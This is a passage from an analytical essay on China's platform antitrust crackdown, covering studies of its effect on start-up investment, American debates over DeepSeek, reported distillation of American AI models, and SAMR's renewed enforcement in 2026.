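In early 2021 many people expected start-ups to benefit. In BloombergQuint's *China’s Startups Hope Tech Crackdown Creates New Opportunities*, Zhou Xiang, who oversaw early-stage investments at China Renaissance, said that venture capitalists used to drop deals for fear that a tech giant would enter the same business, and that the antitrust rules had eased this worry. Angela Zhang said in the same article that start-ups had so far either failed or sold themselves to Alibaba or Tencent, and that the crackdown offered "a third route". She also warned that regulators might target smaller firms. Many start-ups also relied on the giants for money.

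*Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship*, by Ke Rong, Daniel Sokol, Di Zhou and Feng Zhu, tested these hopes and is the best evidence on Yonk and Yang's side. The paper, published in Management Science in 2025, identified 41 industries in which Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Didi, Meituan or JD.com had a strong presence through its main business, a subsidiary or a large investment. These included online retail, payments, games, music, logistics and tutoring. The paper compared them with 127 other industries over the twelve months before and after the Platform Guidelines of February 2021.

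Their difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in the other industries from the change in the exposed ones, assuming that both groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, the summary by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, reports that monthly investments in the exposed industries fell 22.66% relative to the others, and the number of new firms fell 17.37%. The investment count excludes investments by the six platforms, so their own retreat from dealmaking cannot directly account for the result.

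*Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*, a 2023 working paper by Rong, Sokol and colleagues and an earlier version of the study, gives averages that make the comparison easy to work out by hand. An "investment" here is one investor's part in a funding round, so a round with three investors counts as three.

| Monthly average per industry (2023 working paper) | Year before | Year after | Change |
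|---|---|---|---|
| Investments, 41 exposed industries | 3.43 | 3.08 | −0.35 |
| Investments, 127 other industries | 3.84 | 5.18 | +1.34 |
| New firms, 41 exposed industries | 5.91 | 2.90 | −3.01 |
| New firms, 127 other industries | 5.84 | 3.93 | −1.91 |

Monthly investments fell by 0.35 in the exposed industries and rose by 1.34 in the other industries, which gives the estimate of −1.69. About four-fifths of that gap comes from growth in the other industries. The fall in the exposed industries was not statistically significant, so it could be chance. The number of new firms fell steeply in both groups, by 3.01 in the exposed industries and 1.91 in the others, which leaves a gap of −1.10. Nearly two-thirds of the drop in the exposed industries therefore matches a drop in the other industries.

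The same averages are evidence against the claim that investors left China. Multiplying them by the number of industries gives about 628 venture investments a month in this sample before the guidelines and 784 after, a rise of a quarter, although the number did not rise in the platforms' industries. These figures count start-up deals, not the money invested, and they leave out the platforms' own deals and people selling shares on the stock market.

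Most of the gap comes from growth in the other industries, which doesn't matter if the exposed industries would have shared in that growth. Had they grown at the same rate as the others, they would have reached about 4.6 investments a month instead of 3.08. But something else may have been lifting the other industries. If Beijing was steering capital out of consumer internet businesses and into hard technology, as Noah Smith interprets the crackdown, the same pattern would have appeared even without the Platform Guidelines.

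Rong and colleagues ran several checks on this and other worries. The table gives the results from the working paper, converted from logarithms into percentages. (The paper itself gives its main results as 26.73% and 18.72%, because it reads the logarithms directly as percentages. After conversion they are close to the published figures.)

| Version of the comparison | Investments | New firms |
|---|---|---|
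| Main sample | −23.5% | −17.1% |
| Without six education industries | −22.3% | −13.5% |
| Only six months before and after | −28.1% | −16.9% |
| With 16 state-favoured industries added | −21.2% | −17.5% |
| Against the 41 most similar industries | −24.4% | −15.5% |

The check without education shows that the tutoring ban does not explain the result for investments, though it may explain some of the fall in new firms. The six-month version is even more useful because its data stop at the end of July 2021, a week after the tutoring rules and before the gaming limits. Comparing the exposed industries with the industries most similar to them partly addresses the concern about hard technology, but the result for new firms is then only weakly significant.

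The paper also tested 500 random draws of 41 industries and almost never found an effect as large as the real one. It offers this as evidence that some other shock, such as a recession in platform businesses, did not cause the effect. The test is good evidence against a fluke, but it can't rule out a second shock that hit the same 41 industries, because a random draw would miss that shock too.

Timing is a harder problem. The working paper describes a "lack of warning" before the guidelines, but SAMR had published its draft three months earlier, and the stock market had reacted violently. The halt to Ant's share sale and the opening of the Alibaba case also fall within the year that the paper counts as "before" the guidelines. If venture investors had reacted as quickly as shareholders did, the exposed industries should have started to fall behind in November 2020. In the paper's monthly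 estimates, investments didn't fall behind until February 2021, and new firms didn't clearly do so until April, the month of the Alibaba fine. Venture deals take months to arrange, so a delay is plausible. But it means the estimate covers the whole antitrust campaign, and probably the pressure from financial and data regulators as well, and can't be attributed to the guidelines alone.

The study also follows industries for only a year after the guidelines, and a market might need longer to open up. Its main sample leaves out industries that Beijing favoured under its Made in China 2025 plan, such as robotics and new information technology, and it does not measure prices, merchants' profits or progress in AI. Chinese AI companies raised more than 300 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025 (Yicai Global, *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half*, 2026).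 *China records most new unicorn start-ups in 5 years* (Feng, 2026) reports a similar boom in start-ups worth over $1 billion. These reports do not show that the platforms' own markets recovered, but they make it hard to argue that the crackdown did lasting harm to Chinese technology as a whole.

American opponents of regulation have overstated what the study shows. Heather (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, said that investments in the affected industries "dropped by 22.66%", but did not mention that this was relative to other industries. The working paper's averages show an actual drop of about 10%. Heather also called the guidelines China's version of the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which sets special duties for a named list of large platforms. China had no such list, as the working paper points out.

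### Whether the result would carry over to America

Rong and colleagues blame uncertainty, arguing that founders and investors could no longer tell which business models regulators would accept once a company grew large. This fits their findings that the fall was steepest in seed and other early funding, and that new firms in the exposed industries became less likely to resemble the platforms. They say the lesson is not unique to China, because researchers have found similar side effects from privacy laws in Europe and California. That comparison is not very convincing, since privacy laws also impose costs directly on small companies. They were more cautious in the working paper, where they allowed that "uniquely Chinese factors" might have influenced the results.

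If uncertainty is the cause, much depends on how a country enforces its law. SAMR investigated, judged and fined Alibaba in under four months, and Wolters Kluwer thought an appeal highly unlikely. Start-ups also had few precedents to learn from. Of the 107 antitrust decisions SAMR had made about platforms by the end of 2024, ProMarket counts only four on abuse of dominance, and nearly all the rest were about unreported mergers. American agencies generally have to persuade a judge, who publishes reasons that a higher court can review. Angela Zhang wrote in 2021 that China's sudden swing in policy had itself created risks for investors. American courts make such an abrupt swing difficult.

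Studies of share prices support the same conclusion. Huang, Yin and colleagues compared Chinese and American internet companies from 2010 to 2022 and found strong reactions to Chinese antitrust but only minor ones to American and European action. *The Antitrust Crackdown on Big Tech*, another event study, also found no significant effect from American and European enforcement, and attributed this to lengthy court review. However, Zhao, who wrote the first study with Huang and Yin, notes that the outcome of a particular case is *less* certain in America, because the company may well win. Chinese investors seem instead to have feared how far the regulator might go and whom it might pursue next. American share prices may also have barely moved because investors expected little to come of the cases. The data end before courts had ruled on the government's monopoly suits against Google, so they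 provide little evidence of how investors would react to a break-up order.

Another possible explanation for the Chinese result would apply more easily to the United States. Venture capitalists often make their money by selling a start-up to a larger company. If SAMR's merger cases made such sales harder, early investment would fall even if the rules were clear. The House bills of 2021 would have restricted acquisitions by the largest American platforms, so the bills' supporters can't answer this argument just by pointing to independent courts.

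The closest American evidence comes from a cut in enforcement. In 2013 the Justice Department closed four of its seven antitrust field offices, in Atlanta, Cleveland, Dallas and Philadelphia, to save money. Wentian Zhang's *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments* (2024) followed 10,444 start-ups from 2008 to 2017 and compared those whose nearest office was now farther away with those whose distance had not changed. Venture investment in the affected start-ups fell 17% relative to the others, and they applied for fewer patents. The number of start-ups getting their first venture funding fell 11.8% in the affected states relative to the rest.

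The losses came mainly in concentrated industries, where dominant companies have the most power to shut others out. There was also no sign that weaker enforcement helped investors sell their stakes, since acquisitions of the affected start-ups did not rise and fewer of them went public.

This study has much the same weakness as the Chinese one. The offices that stayed open were in San Francisco, New York and Chicago, so the comparison group includes the places where American venture capital was booming, which could explain some of the gap. Wentian Zhang checked that the two groups had moved in parallel before 2013 and that the affected states' economies did not weaken afterwards, but neither check would detect the effect of a technology boom in California. The field offices also worked mostly on price-fixing, bid-rigging and local abuses, which are very different from a case against Google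 or Amazon.

Even so, the study contradicts the idea that antitrust always affects investment the same way. Start-ups in America lost funding when routine enforcement stopped, while those in the Chinese platforms' markets lost ground when enforcement arrived all at once after years of almost none. Americans who want steadier enforcement through the courts can accept both findings, but those who want Washington to move as fast as SAMR did have more reason to worry about the Chinese one.

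## The easing, DeepSeek and the return of enforcement

After July 2023 Beijing spent a year and a half reassuring its technology companies. In January 2025 the little-known Chinese firm DeepSeek released an AI model that came close to the best American ones, and within weeks Americans on both sides of the antitrust argument were citing it as evidence. In 2026 SAMR went back to punishing platform companies.

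### What Beijing eased

On 7 July 2023, the day of Ant's fine, the central bank also fined Tencent and its payments arm about 2.99 billion yuan. Within days, the government was encouraging platform companies. According to China Briefing's *China Signals Support for Platform Companies Amid Easing 'Tech Crackdown'*, Premier Li Qiang met the big platform companies in Beijing and called for regular communication with them. On 12 July the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, published a set of "green-light" investments by platform companies, the kind it wanted to see more of. It said the ten largest platforms had spent more than 500 billion yuan on research and development between 2020 and 2022.

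The NDRC's examples included Tencent's investment in Enflame, a Shanghai company that develops AI chips, and JD.com's spending on its supply chain. These examples fit Noah Smith's reading of the crackdown. The research total isn't broken down by year, so it can't be used to tell whether the crackdown slowed the platforms' spending, but spending doesn't appear to have collapsed.

Alibaba waited another year, until SAMR declared its three-year rectification over on 30 August 2024, according to KrASIA's *China's "entrepreneurship for everyone" era ends as state sets agenda*. On 17 February 2025 Xi Jinping met private entrepreneurs in Beijing, and state television showed Jack Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, at the meeting.

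The Platform Guidelines and the higher maximum fines of 2022 stayed in force, so SAMR could act against the platforms again whenever it chose.

### How Americans read DeepSeek

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that used AI to make trading decisions. It released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. Its low reported cost set off a sharp fall in American technology shares.

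In a speech on 13 March 2024, while she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan had already argued that fostering national champions slows innovation and is an especially poor policy for AI, according to Mintz's *FTC Chair Khan* (2024).

She applied this to DeepSeek in *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants* (2025), which the New York Times published on 4 February. She wrote that the giants had told Washington for years that AI progress required enormous investment and that the government must protect them from competition to keep America ahead. DeepSeek had now challenged them "on the cheap", despite an American ban on selling advanced chips to Chinese firms. Khan called DeepSeek "the canary in the coal mine" and concluded that the giants were vulnerable because they had kept their position by buying rivals and shutting others out.

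Khan's other examples were American companies. Boeing, which a former White House adviser had called a "de facto national champion", bought its last domestic rival in 1997 and then deteriorated. In 2017 Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's AI models, but made little use of it until its researchers left for younger companies. She did not mention the Alibaba fine or any other part of the crackdown.

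In Brookings' *DeepSeek is not a good reason for Big Tech to become more powerful* (2025), Tom Wheeler wrote that national champions are "at the heart of China's AI policies". He said Beijing had "anointed" Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba and given them subsidies and helpful policies, but a hedge fund then beat them. His 2021 essays had instead described Beijing as embracing competition. The two positions are compatible if Beijing restrained Alibaba as a shopping company while favouring it as an AI developer, but Wheeler did not explain the change.

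What R1 implies for antitrust depends a good deal on whether OpenAI, which made R1's closest American rivals, counts as a start-up or a giant. Wheeler lists it with Anthropic and DeepSeek among the "disruptive startups". On that description, R1 was one start-up catching up with another, which is weak evidence that Google or Meta had grown complacent. The law professor Ganesh Sitaraman, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, instead lists OpenAI with Microsoft, Meta and Google as one of the "American AI giants", which makes R1 a case of a small firm beating large ones. Each label has some basis, since OpenAI was a newcomer that relied on billions of dollars from Microsoft, but an argument about market structure shouldn't depend on which one a writer picks.

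Khan's critics thought her own example refuted her. In *DeepSeek's Direct Challenge to Antitrust Orthodoxy* (2025), Mark Jamison of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the cases against the giants rest on the assumption that newcomers can't get the resources and scale needed to compete. He concluded from DeepSeek's success that such barriers are "always temporary", and added that breaking up companies would only hinder their AI work. City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine, argued that DeepSeek could not have succeeded if the giants were as dominant as Khan suggests.

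That is a valid objection to the claim that only giants can build good AI models, but the giants made that claim themselves, and Khan was attacking it too. It is a weaker objection to her charge that they buy or exclude their rivals. A Chinese company backed by a hedge fund was hard for Google or Meta to buy and did not depend on them to reach customers in China, but an American start-up may have neither advantage.

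Jamison also extended the lesson to search, online retail, social media and advertising, the markets that the antitrust cases are about, though DeepSeek had entered none of them. His point has some merit for search, because people can ask a chatbot a question they would once have typed into Google, and Wheeler reports a theory that Google held back its own chatbot for that reason. But R1 provides almost no evidence about Amazon's power over merchants or Facebook's dominance of social networks.

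The reported cost also understated DeepSeek's total spending. City Journal put its spending on computing at a reported $5 million. That figure came from DeepSeek's account of V3, the earlier model on which it built R1, and covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Khan wrote more cautiously that nobody knew precisely how much more efficient DeepSeek's models were.

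City Journal and Khan agree more than their tone suggests. The magazine wants regulators to ensure that incumbents "can't use their market power to squash emerging alternatives", which reasonably describes the aim of her lawsuits. They disagree about how often incumbents succeed in squashing alternatives, and the example of a single firm in another country can't settle that.

ITIF disputed a different claim, that China innovates more *because* it cracked down on its technology companies. It attributed this claim to "proponents of aggressive antitrust policies" without naming any. Khan doesn't make the claim in her article, and Wheeler nearly argues the opposite in his, presenting DeepSeek as a success despite Beijing's favouritism. ITIF also denied that there had been a real crackdown and argued that Beijing wants "massive firms to go out and conquer the world", and even encourages or requires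 mergers. Near the end of the column, though, it conceded that DeepSeek "does not vindicate or discredit antitrust policies".

### Whether the crackdown helped produce DeepSeek

The causal claim that ITIF attacked is still worth testing, because it would matter a great deal if it were true.

R1 came out four weeks before Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs, so Xi's welcome cannot have produced it, though R1 may well have encouraged the welcome. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, as the crackdown was winding down, and was never one of its targets. SAMR had not freed it from an exclusive contract either. If the crackdown helped DeepSeek, it did so indirectly, by pushing engineers or investors out of consumer internet companies and into AI.

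The investment figures only weakly support this idea. Venture capital and private equity investment in China fell 38.7% in the first half of 2024 from a year earlier, KrASIA reports, while AI start-ups raised some of the year's largest rounds, including $1 billion for Moonshot AI and $400 million for Zhipu AI. But the observers in that article mainly blamed the decline on the separation of the American and Chinese economies. American pension funds and universities had stopped putting money into Chinese venture funds, and Chinese data rules had made it harder to list in New York.

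Local governments replaced some of the lost money, but many wanted jobs and tax revenue, so they preferred companies that build factories, such as makers of robots and drones, over small software laboratories. In any case, the hedge fund financed DeepSeek, so even a clear shift of venture capital towards AI would not explain R1.

The crackdown may have pushed Chinese engineers from platform companies into AI, but the evidence for this is thin. Investors and programmers all over the world turned to AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. To credit the crackdown, one would have to show that Chinese engineers moved in larger numbers, or sooner, than engineers in countries that had not cracked down on their platforms.

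Another explanation is that Chinese developers used distillation, training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. Jamison wrote in February 2025 that DeepSeek had "reportedly exploited loopholes in American AI platforms". By 2026 the American and Chinese governments were in dispute over the practice. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that, according to one American official, Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. China's commerce ministry had rejected the accusation in July, according to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry said it was hard to explain by copying why Chinese and American models were appearing close together.

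The most detailed numbers come from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) describes Anthropic's September report, in which the company accused seven Chinese developers of relaying their customers' requests through Claude and collecting the answers.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million |
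| Moonshot AI | About 23 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million, within 14 days |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | Just over 400,000 |

MiniMax and SenseTime were the other two. Anthropic's report covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, so it cannot show how DeepSeek trained R1 a year earlier, but it complicates both American readings of DeepSeek. If copying explains much of the progress, then Chinese start-ups depended on the companies they were supposed to have outdone, and the barriers Jamison described fell only for companies that followed a leader. A company that catches up by distillation also does not learn from it how to overtake the leader.

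The list of names also bears on Wheeler's argument. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax are young AI companies, while Alibaba and Xiaomi are giants, and Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of the exchanges. Those counts measure how heavily each company used Claude, not how good its models are, but they do show that Alibaba was still working on AI on a very large scale five years after its record fine. "Start-ups beat the champions" was a fair summary of one month in 2025, but not of Chinese AI since then, in which both kinds of company compete.

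### SAMR returns to the platforms

In early 2025, during a lull in enforcement, ITIF wrote that Chinese firms face "little to no scrutiny at home". Enforcement increased sharply the following year.

| 2026 | Target | Agency and legal basis | Outcome | Antitrust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Meta's purchase of Manus | NDRC; foreign-investment security review | Prohibition | No |
| May | Tencent's purchase of Ximalaya | SAMR; merger review | Approval with conditions | Yes |
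| First half | Platforms hosting "ghost takeaways" | SAMR; food safety | 3.597 billion yuan in penalties | No |
| June | Huolala | SAMR; Anti-Monopoly Law | Lower commissions; refunds | Yes |
| July | Trip.com | SAMR; abuse of dominance | 5.179 billion yuan penalty | Yes |
| September | Travel units of Meituan and Alibaba, plus Tongcheng and Tujia | SAMR's Beijing branch; unfair competition law | Investigation | Closely related |
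| September | DeepSeek and Moonshot AI | Cyberspace Administration; user data | Investigation | No |

Trip.com, which runs China's leading travel site, Ctrip, received the heaviest antitrust penalty of the year. Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026) reports that hotels complained to SAMR in 2025 and that SAMR opened a case in January 2026. SAMR found that Trip.com dominated online hotel booking and had used its rules, software and control over hotels' visibility to force certain hotels to work with it exclusively and give it the lowest price anywhere on the internet.

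SAMR fined Trip.com 3.521 billion yuan and confiscated 1.658 billion yuan in illegal gains, a total of about $760 million. It also ordered the company to refund 122 million yuan it had taken from hotels. The fine alone was slightly larger than Meituan's in 2021 but far smaller than Alibaba's.

The exclusivity demand repeated Alibaba's offence, but the price demand was new to Chinese platform cases. A hotel bound by the price demand can't offer lower prices on a rival booking site, so the rival gains little by charging lower commissions. The Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023 over a similar practice, accusing it of punishing sellers who offered lower prices elsewhere. In 2025 ITIF complained that the agency was "doing Beijing's work" by seeking information about Amazon's pricing from Temu, a Chinese competitor. Seventeen months later, Beijing fined the Chinese travel giant for much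 the same conduct.

SAMR also repeated an earlier approach when Tencent wanted to buy Ximalaya, an online audio company. DoNews' *市场监管总局*, a running list of news about the regulator, records that SAMR approved the deal in May on condition that Tencent did not raise prices, sign exclusive licences or stop hosts from publishing on other platforms. Ten days later Tencent promised to end its existing exclusive audio contracts, as it had once been required to do with its exclusive music contracts.

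Other actions that year are harder to compare with anything in America. SAMR was running sixteen campaigns against what officials call "involution", meaning price wars that wear companies out. As part of this effort, it told Huolala, a freight app, to stop using algorithms to push down drivers' earnings. The company cut its average commission from about 11% to about 9%, saving drivers more than 1.3 billion yuan a year, according to 法治网's *用好法律"工具箱" 打好监管"组合拳"* (2026). Americans who share Khan's view that antitrust should protect workers and suppliers as well as shoppers might approve, but those who judge enforcement by consumer prices would be uneasy about a regulator that wants less price competition.

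Journalists again confused antitrust with other violations. Despite its headline, the Straits Times' *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations* (2026) reports that the Meituan unit is suspected of breaking unfair competition law, a separate statute. The "ghost takeaway" penalties were for failing to police restaurants on delivery apps. Adding them to the Trip.com penalty would overstate the 2026 antitrust total by about 70%, the same mistake people made with Ant and Didi.

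China's ban on Meta's purchase of Manus, a promising start-up, can cause a worse confusion, because it looks like the merger control American reformers want but rests on rules about foreign buyers and national security. Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and had moved its base from China to Singapore. BNN Bloomberg's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that the NDRC's investment-security office prohibited the purchase on 27 April and told the parties to withdraw. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, the Beijing lawyer Kenneth Zhou (2026) thinks it is probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector. Because the rules apply to foreign buyers, they would not have stopped Alibaba from buying Manus.

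By August Manus was preparing to operate independently again, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026). KrASIA had reported in 2024 that some Chinese founders were seeking residency in places like Singapore to attract American money. After the veto, they can no longer count on a move abroad to put their companies beyond Beijing's reach. An investor who hopes to sell such a company to an American giant now has to consider that Beijing may block the sale, wherever the head office is. If making startups harder to sell discourages early investment, the veto could have that effect without any antitrust enforcement.

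The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates data, also summoned all seven AI companies in Anthropic's report and then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot, Stan writes, citing The Information. It was concerned that Chinese users' data might have reached Anthropic when the companies passed requests to Claude. It did not focus on Alibaba, which had by far the most exchanges with Claude.

SAMR has mainly tried to support advanced technology. On 2 December 2026 it presented its antitrust plans for the five years to 2030, which the state news site 新华网 reported in *"十五五"时期反垄断监管着力点明确* (2026). It plans to bring more cases against platform companies over their use of data and algorithms, and to speed up merger approval for makers of chips and AI-powered robots. SAMR announced no case against an AI developer, but said it would study "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a young rival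 to shut it down. The House bills of 2021 would have restricted such purchases.

SAMR's totals for 2021 to 2025, released the same day, give some support to ITIF's account of Beijing. SAMR reviewed 3,667 mergers in those years, attached conditions to 19 and blocked two, one of them Huya–DouYu. Competition authorities everywhere approve nearly all the mergers they review, but these figures still don't fit an agency that is hostile to size. SAMR also closed 369 cases over cartels, abuse of dominance and unlawful mergers. Of these, 107 were unreported deals that it penalised in 2021 alone, so enforcement was heavily concentrated at the start of the period, which fits Angela Zhang's account of sudden swings.

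SAMR may now be trying to make the swings less alarming. 袁 (2026), in *市场监管总局：依法规制平台企业新型垄断行为*, reports that SAMR plans rules for setting antitrust penalties, so that similar offences draw similar fines. Khoo and colleagues attributed the panic over Alibaba's shares partly to the lack of such rules. Published standards would help investors estimate the penalty the next time SAMR opens a case, but not predict when it will open one.
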